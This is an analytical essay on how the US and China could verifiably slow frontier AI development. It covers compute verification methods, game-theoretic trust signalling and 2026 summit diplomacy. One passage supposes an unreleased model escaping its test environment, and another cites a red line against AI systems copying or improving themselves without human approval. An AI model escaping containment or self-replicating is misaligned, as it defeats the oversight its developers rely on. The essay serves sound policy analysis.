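Inspectors have a harder task in a data centre than in a nuclear plant. Uranium for a bomb is much more enriched than uranium for a power station, and inspectors can measure the difference. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) observes that computations leave no such physical trace. Nuclear inspectors can also schedule visits by estimating how long a state would need to produce enough uranium for one weapon. Nobody can make an equally reliable estimate for AI, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one at a time for lessons about AI, which is better than copying the agency as a whole.

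Inspectors can count chips, check how they are connected and look for undeclared equipment. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that later inspections reveal less. Governments can also limit when and where inspectors go. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but only for a set period. A time limit works better for destroyed weapons than for AI, because a data centre can pass inspection one month and train a forbidden model the next.

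To check the computations themselves, Harack and colleagues propose a system that would keep each country's code, data and models secret:

1. Both sides inspect a data centre's hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can tamper with it.
2. As the chips work, the equipment produces short codes called cryptographic commitments. Each is like a fingerprint of the code, data or model involved. It does not reveal the contents, but it lets others check later that the contents are the same.
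3. The country later brings the original material to a neutral data centre, which the two sides build and guard together. The fingerprints show whether the material is genuine.
4. The other side's tests run on the material there, and only the results leave the building.

The tests have to stay secret as well. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that a country could prepare a model to pass if it knew the questions in advance. A test of knowledge about biological weapons might also contain dangerous information.

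The fingerprints could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, which lets others confirm which code ran on private data without seeing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used this kind of technology to run jointly inspected code on data they kept secret from one another. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for checks on commercial models, but it was not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China. A government with secrets to protect would be unwise to assume that neither country could break it.

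Separate devices on a data centre's network cables could also produce the fingerprints. These devices can use older, simpler chips, so the two countries could inspect them more easily or make them together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install them in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are still unclear.

Engineers have begun to test whether verification works. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips that combines devices on the network with recomputation, which means repeating some of the recorded work to check that it gives the same results. A startup called Lucid Computing is testing other methods on racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes. These projects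 should show whether the methods work against a determined opponent, but they involve only a few racks, while a slowdown would cover millions of chips.

The system has two limits that better engineering will not remove. A hidden data centre produces no fingerprints, so a country would still need satellites, spies and chip records to find it. Governments may also insist on a delay between a computation and its inspection. A longer delay protects more secrets but lowers d, because a cheat might finish before the inspection.

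### Chips that enforce the rules

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would build the rules into the hardware. Ammann and others have proposed a secure processor that monitors what goes in and out of an AI chip and blocks any forbidden computation, such as part of a training run above an agreed size. The processor would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. An agreed group of countries could update the rules, and anyone could examine the design. Because the chip would check itself, it would not need to report its owner's activities to a rival.

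This would prevent a breakout rather than just reveal one, which is valuable if a breakout could succeed quickly. But China would have to trust that American-designed chips contained no hidden means of spying or shutdown, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei's chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. One reader of the proposal questioned whether Xi would accept it. New chips would also take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

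Zero-knowledge proofs are purely mathematical, so they would avoid the problem of trusting hardware. They let a developer prove a statement about its model, such as that it meets a safety standard, without revealing anything else. But they require so much computing power that, without a breakthrough, they will be practical only for narrow uses.

### People who know

A researcher or technician may know about a secret project that no instrument can detect. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and inspectors learned of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. Harack and colleagues say that governments could set up interviews and similar arrangements faster than most technical systems, but do not recommend making an agreement depend on them. A witness may lie, and an interview about a training run could reveal military secrets.

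These arrangements might also work better in the United States than in China. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections threaten a closed state more than an open one, because the open state's press has already published much of what inspectors might learn. American employees can probably also speak out more safely than Chinese ones. If so, Beijing would be more likely to learn of an American breakout than Washington would be to learn of a Chinese one, and American negotiators would have reason to demand more technical checks in return.

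### Combining what is ready

Several weak ways of detecting cheating can combine into a strong one. If satellites, chip records and whistleblowers had independent chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 71 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because a clever cheat would look for a single way to evade all three, such as a small site that runs on smuggled chips and employs only trusted staff.

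The most precise methods are also the least ready. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) said that the world lacked the tools to slow the frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes those now working on the problem as a small group of engineers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese scholars, studies the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries. Such joint work matters because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other side has examined.

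The US and China may reach an agreement before better verification technology is ready. The scenario in josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, begins after a warning shot, an accident serious enough to change minds. If one happened soon, the two governments would have to rely on satellites, chip records, visiting inspectors and informants. These can check whether a large data centre exists, how many chips it holds and whether it is switched off, but not whether a model stays within a limit on what it can do. A related problem is that researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write an ideal rule, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases its analysis on limits on training compute.

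A slowdown that began in the next year or two might therefore have to limit or shut down the largest groups of chips, including some that hospitals and businesses use. Losing part of the benefit of existing systems would lower R. Governments could return those chips to ordinary use as better methods let them show what the chips were doing.

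## Reassurance between Washington and Beijing

Inspection can show whether a rival is keeping to a limit, but before two governments agree on one, each must judge whether the other would return its restraint or take advantage of it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this judgement in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the later book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Kydd uses "trust" to mean the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

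### What makes a signal informative

Kydd's model has two types of state. A willing state has the payoffs of a stag hunt, so it holds back if it expects its rival to do the same. An exploiter has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and races even when certain that its rival will hold back. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. Both types want to look trustworthy, exploiters because a trusting rival is easier to exploit. A friendly gesture is therefore informative only if an exploiter would be less willing to make it than a willing state would be.

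As an illustration, suppose Washington sees a 40 per cent chance that Beijing is willing. Beijing then takes a step that 90 per cent of willing governments would take, but only 30 per cent of exploiters. Bayes' rule gives Washington's new estimate:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 2/3

This is just enough for Washington to hold back in the 4-3-2-0 game, with no margin for the chance that a willing Beijing would race because it mistrusted Washington.

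The update depends on how much more likely a willing state is than an exploiter to take the step. If 95 per cent of willing governments and 90 per cent of exploiters would take it, Washington's estimate rises only from 40 to 41 per cent. Beijing would have to take 21 such independent steps to raise it to 2/3. Inaction can also change the estimate, which would fall from 40 to about 9 per cent if Beijing did not take the step in the first example.

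A signal is more convincing when it requires a larger sacrifice from an exploiter than from a willing state, for example because it gives up something that only a breakout would need. A large sacrifice is not enough by itself. In the 4-3-2-0 game, a willing state gains 2 points if trust turns a mutual race into mutual restraint. An exploiter with T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 gains 3 points by racing against a rival that trusts it. The exploiter would therefore give up more to gain that trust, and a gesture that required the same sacrifice from both would deter the willing state first.

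Kydd showed that states can also test each other by cooperating in two rounds. Suppose a fraction a of the total stakes is in the first round and the rest in the second, and each state is 40 per cent sure that the other is willing. Willing states hold back in the first round and exploiters race. In the second round, states hold back only if both did so in the first. With the payoffs above, each type can expect:

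| | Hold back first | Race first |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing state** | 2.8 − 1.2a | 2 + 0.4a |
| **Exploiter** | 3.2 − 2a | 2 + 1.2a |

A willing state holds back first only if the first round contains no more than 50 per cent of the stakes, because it is too afraid to take part when more is at risk. An exploiter races at once if the first round contains more than 37.5 per cent. If the round is smaller than that, the exploiter does better to behave well and cheat later, when there is more to gain. A first round containing between 37.5 and 50 per cent of the stakes therefore reveals each state's type.

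Two willing states can therefore start cooperating when each is only 40 per cent sure the other is willing, although a single round would require 67 per cent. But if each is less than about 22 per cent sure, no first step can get cooperation started in this example.

Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

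### Three summits and two sets of texts

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first meeting they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety and endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found that the two governments meant different things by the term. Washington publicized a set of deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine, a result she called a "mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity makes it easier to reach an agreement, but harder to tell later whether the other side has kept it.

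Former American officials defended the planned talks in July because they expected them to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A side that planned to exploit the other would want to attend for the same reason, so agreeing to talk reveals little about either side's intentions.

In talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. A few days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

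Xi's state visit followed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in one of its eight items. The governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

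*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. Beijing expected the next exchange "in November 2026" and Washington "by November 2026". Washington also called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI, so the title does not mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines that far exceed human ability. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Beijing's text still uses "AI".

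Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a definition, if Washington discovered an accident that Beijing had not reported, it could not tell whether Beijing had hidden it or thought it too small to mention.

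It is unclear whether the November round took place. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that officials would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and create the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such session. Neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers the interview Bessent gave on his return.

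Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions.

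Trump gave yet another account of the outcome. He told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Because the guardrails are undefined, neither leader has yet accepted a limit that he could break.

### Signals that would carry more weight

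A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons could prevent a dangerous accident, but it is weak evidence that a government would honour a slowdown, because a country can race to train a superintelligence while its officers approve every missile launch. Opening the incident channel is also weak evidence at first, since a government planning to race can open it and then decide what to report.

Using the channel would be more informative. Suppose an unreleased Chinese model escaped its test environment and Beijing warned Washington before anyone else found out. A government planning a breakout would have strong reasons to stay silent, because the warning would reveal an embarrassing failure and something about the secret system that caused it.

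Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that Washington show it does not mean to use AI to undermine the Chinese leadership's authority. If Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, they argue, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, combine its AI companies into a national champion, or build an enormous data centre faster than the United States could. Reassurance would give Chinese leaders room to take precautions.

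One proposal is for the US government to pay for large-scale repairs to open source software, which people in both countries use. This passes Kydd's test fairly well, because a government saving software flaws for an attack would not want to repair them. But the signal would be imperfect, because such a government could repair most flaws and keep the most useful ones for itself.

Brundage and Werner also recommend following the example of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An equivalent for AI might let each side try its monitoring equipment in one of the other's large data centres. This would improve verification and serve as a signal, since a government that needed the site for a secret project would be reluctant to invite its rival in.

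| Step | Would a government planning to race hesitate? |
|---|---|
| Joining the dialogue | Hardly: it can learn about its rival |
| Opening the incident channel | Hardly: it can choose what to report |
| Reporting a serious accident with an unreleased model | Yes: the report would reveal secret work |
| Promising human control of military decisions | Hardly: the promise does not limit training |
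| Repairing software that both countries use | Somewhat: it would lose flaws it could exploit |
| Letting the rival monitor a large data centre | Yes, if it needed that site for a breakout |

So far the two governments have publicly agreed only to the steps in this table that an exploiter would find easy. Cautious governments also begin with easy steps, so this does not show that either is an exploiter. The dialogue may still help by letting officials define terms and learn whom to call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

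### Rivalry in the same weeks

Each government also interprets the other's promises in light of what else the other does. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He saw no conflict between this competition and the understanding on military AI.

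There may be no conflict for military AI, but a slowdown is different because it would limit the competition itself. Suppose Beijing starts out 40 per cent sure that Washington is willing. It sees an American gesture as strong as the one in the first example, and then a measure that exploiters are twice as likely to take as willing governments are. The gesture raises Beijing's estimate to 67 per cent, but the measure lowers it to 50, which is too low for Beijing to cooperate in the 4-3-2-0 game.

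Chip restrictions may not be twice as likely to come from an exploiter, since a willing government that feared a Chinese breakout would also have good reason to impose them. China's conduct is just as ambiguous. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips and thought China was trying to build its own supply. Both could be preparation for a race, or a sensible response to a supplier that keeps changing the rules.

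Trump's statements also make an American offer to slow down harder to believe. Berkowitz recalls that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI. In Shenzhen, on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump said he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress" the technology and would not allow them. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that he wants to reduce accidents while speeding up the race.

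Both governments have reasons to keep the relationship calm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, which gives it regular meetings and senior officials but also exposes it to tariff disputes. If one side cancelled a round of talks over soybeans, the other would learn nothing about its rival's AI plans but might still be alarmed.

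### What Beijing means by keeping AI under control

Xi's remark in Shenzhen is consistent with earlier Chinese policy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 lists preventing loss of control as a principle. The framework is guidance and not a treaty, but it is addressed to Chinese developers and officials. That makes it somewhat better evidence of real concern than a remark to an American president, because a government that only wanted to mislead Washington would have little reason to distract its own engineers with a danger it thought imaginary.

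Some leading Chinese specialists take the danger seriously. In March 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in a statement issued in Beijing. The statement called for red lines, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. An agreement to slow the automation of AI research would need a rule much like this.

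Official phrases about control leave more room for interpretation. "Under human control" can mean that people can still correct a powerful system, or that the state controls who uses AI and what it outputs. A government worried only about AI's users and outputs might tighten censorship and licensing while racing for superintelligence. Only a government's worry that people couldn't correct a powerful system raises its estimate of q, the chance that the winner of a race loses control, and so helps make the race a stag hunt.

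Chinese specialists also differ over what talks with Washington can achieve. In an assessment published after the May summit, Fudan University (2026) judged that the leaders had put AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. This optimism is compatible with the distrust that Geopolitechs found among other Chinese analysts, and a scientist can fear losing control of AI while still suspecting American motives.

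The governments also disagree about where any wider rules should come from. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomes the bilateral talks but describes the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, takes nearly the opposite position. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes his warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and his rejection of "a globalist scheme of control". A slowdown between the two countries could avoid this dispute at first, but it would return if the deal involved inspectors from other countries or rules for other countries' chips.

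### Who else is sending signals

Kydd treats each state as one player that chooses its own signals. In practice Beijing hears from the Treasury, which leads the talks, and the Commerce Department, which restricts chips, as well as from the White House science office, AI companies and Congress. Bessent publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chip restrictions, then played down their differences in November. When officials disagree in public, a rival finds it harder to tell which statements are policy.

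*Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement from July, is an unusually credible signal of its signers' views because many of them would lose money or interesting work if development slowed. It does not commit the American government to anything, but Beijing can learn from it that people inside the laboratories are worried about the danger, and some of them might expose a secret breakout. Washington has no comparable statement from China, but Chinese employees cannot speak as freely, so their silence is poor evidence that they are less worried.

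Company leaders' intentions are harder to judge. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an advocate of a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI. Anthropic has since joined OpenAI in calling for coordinated pacing. Beijing could see this as a change of mind after alarming incidents, or as an attempt by the leading companies to stay ahead.

Some Americans share the second suspicion. They argue that pacing protects incumbents, because the biggest companies can best afford audits and licences, and slower progress at the frontier gives challengers fewer chances to overtake them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour.

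The strength of this objection depends on the rules. Expensive licences for every developer would favour OpenAI and Anthropic over new companies. A ceiling that applied only to the most capable models could instead weaken their position by letting makers of open-weight models catch up. A company that supported the second kind of rule would be giving up more, so its support would be better evidence that it believed the danger was real.

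On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither measure limits how fast the companies develop AI. Auditors could still help with a later slowdown if they gained enough access to see which models a company was training. Chinese officials would then want to know whether the American auditors were independent and whether China could check their work.

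Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. A law would be a stronger signal than a presidential promise because a later president could not cancel it alone. A treaty would be stronger still, but it would need votes from two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore from both parties.

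The same Congress could also make reassurance harder, because it can restrict trade with China while the president is offering to cooperate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the changing politics in Washington to test the truce. Before making concessions to Trump, Beijing may therefore want to know what Congress will accept. China's one-party system avoids this problem, but it gives outsiders fewer ways to learn whether a promise has support beyond the top leader.

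### Mazarr's case for restraint without a halt

Michael Mazarr's proposal at RAND, Resilient Equilibrium, would require less of the two governments than a slowdown. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington could make this part of its official doctrine. The two countries would also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.

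He admits that promises alone are too weak because the two countries trust each other too little. He wants to support them with better intelligence about each other's AI programmes and with restraint that the other side can see. If the United States gained a powerful new capability and did not use it to dominate others, China would have some evidence of its intentions. Such restraint is a stronger signal than a promise because a state that planned to exploit its advantage would give up more by waiting than one that did not.

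Most of the plan concerns resilience. Mazarr would harden infrastructure, improve computer security, prepare the public for disruptions, and protect AI facilities by dispersing or hiding them. In the two-round example, suppose resilience makes being exploited less damaging, raising S from 0 to 1. Two willing states can then tell each other from exploiters when the first round contains between 46 and 80 per cent of the stakes, instead of between 37.5 and 50 per cent. The minimum trust needed for any first step to work falls from about 22 per cent to 12.5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why defence can help cooperation even when it does not improve a rival's intentions.

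Hiding and scattering data centres, as the plan proposes, would make them more likely to survive an attack, but it would also make a slowdown harder because inspectors would be less likely to find them. A country that wanted both resilience and an enforceable limit would have to protect its sites in ways the other side could still monitor, for example with stronger buildings and spare equipment.

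Mazarr's case also depends on how superintelligence arrives. He expects many small advances, at different times in different fields, with no single moment at which one country could disarm the other. He thinks that neither government now acts as though such a moment is close, and that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. If he is right, T is lower than Aschenbrenner supposes, and a country can safely wait and respond. If AI research speeds up suddenly, governments might have to choose before gradual reassurance has had much effect. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change both sides' behaviour.

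### Why sceptics expect no broad deal

Sceptics think even patient reassurance will produce only narrow agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition had not changed. It predicted that future talks would manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. The record so far fits that forecast, because the two governments have agreed to discuss AI and warn each other about incidents while competing as hard as before.

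Testing commitments also builds trust in Kydd's model, so larger cooperation could still follow if the sceptics' forecast is right. But a test must risk enough to tempt an exploiter to cheat, and governments that mistrust each other tend to choose tests that risk almost nothing. They can complete many of those and still not know whether the other side would keep to a slowdown.

The sceptics' case is strongest if Beijing is almost certainly unwilling to cooperate. Someone who shares NIPP's expectation that China would cheat might put the chance that Beijing is willing at 5 per cent, which is too low to justify any first step in the two-round example, even with Mazarr's resilience. A signal as strong as the one in the first illustration would raise that chance only to about 14 per cent.
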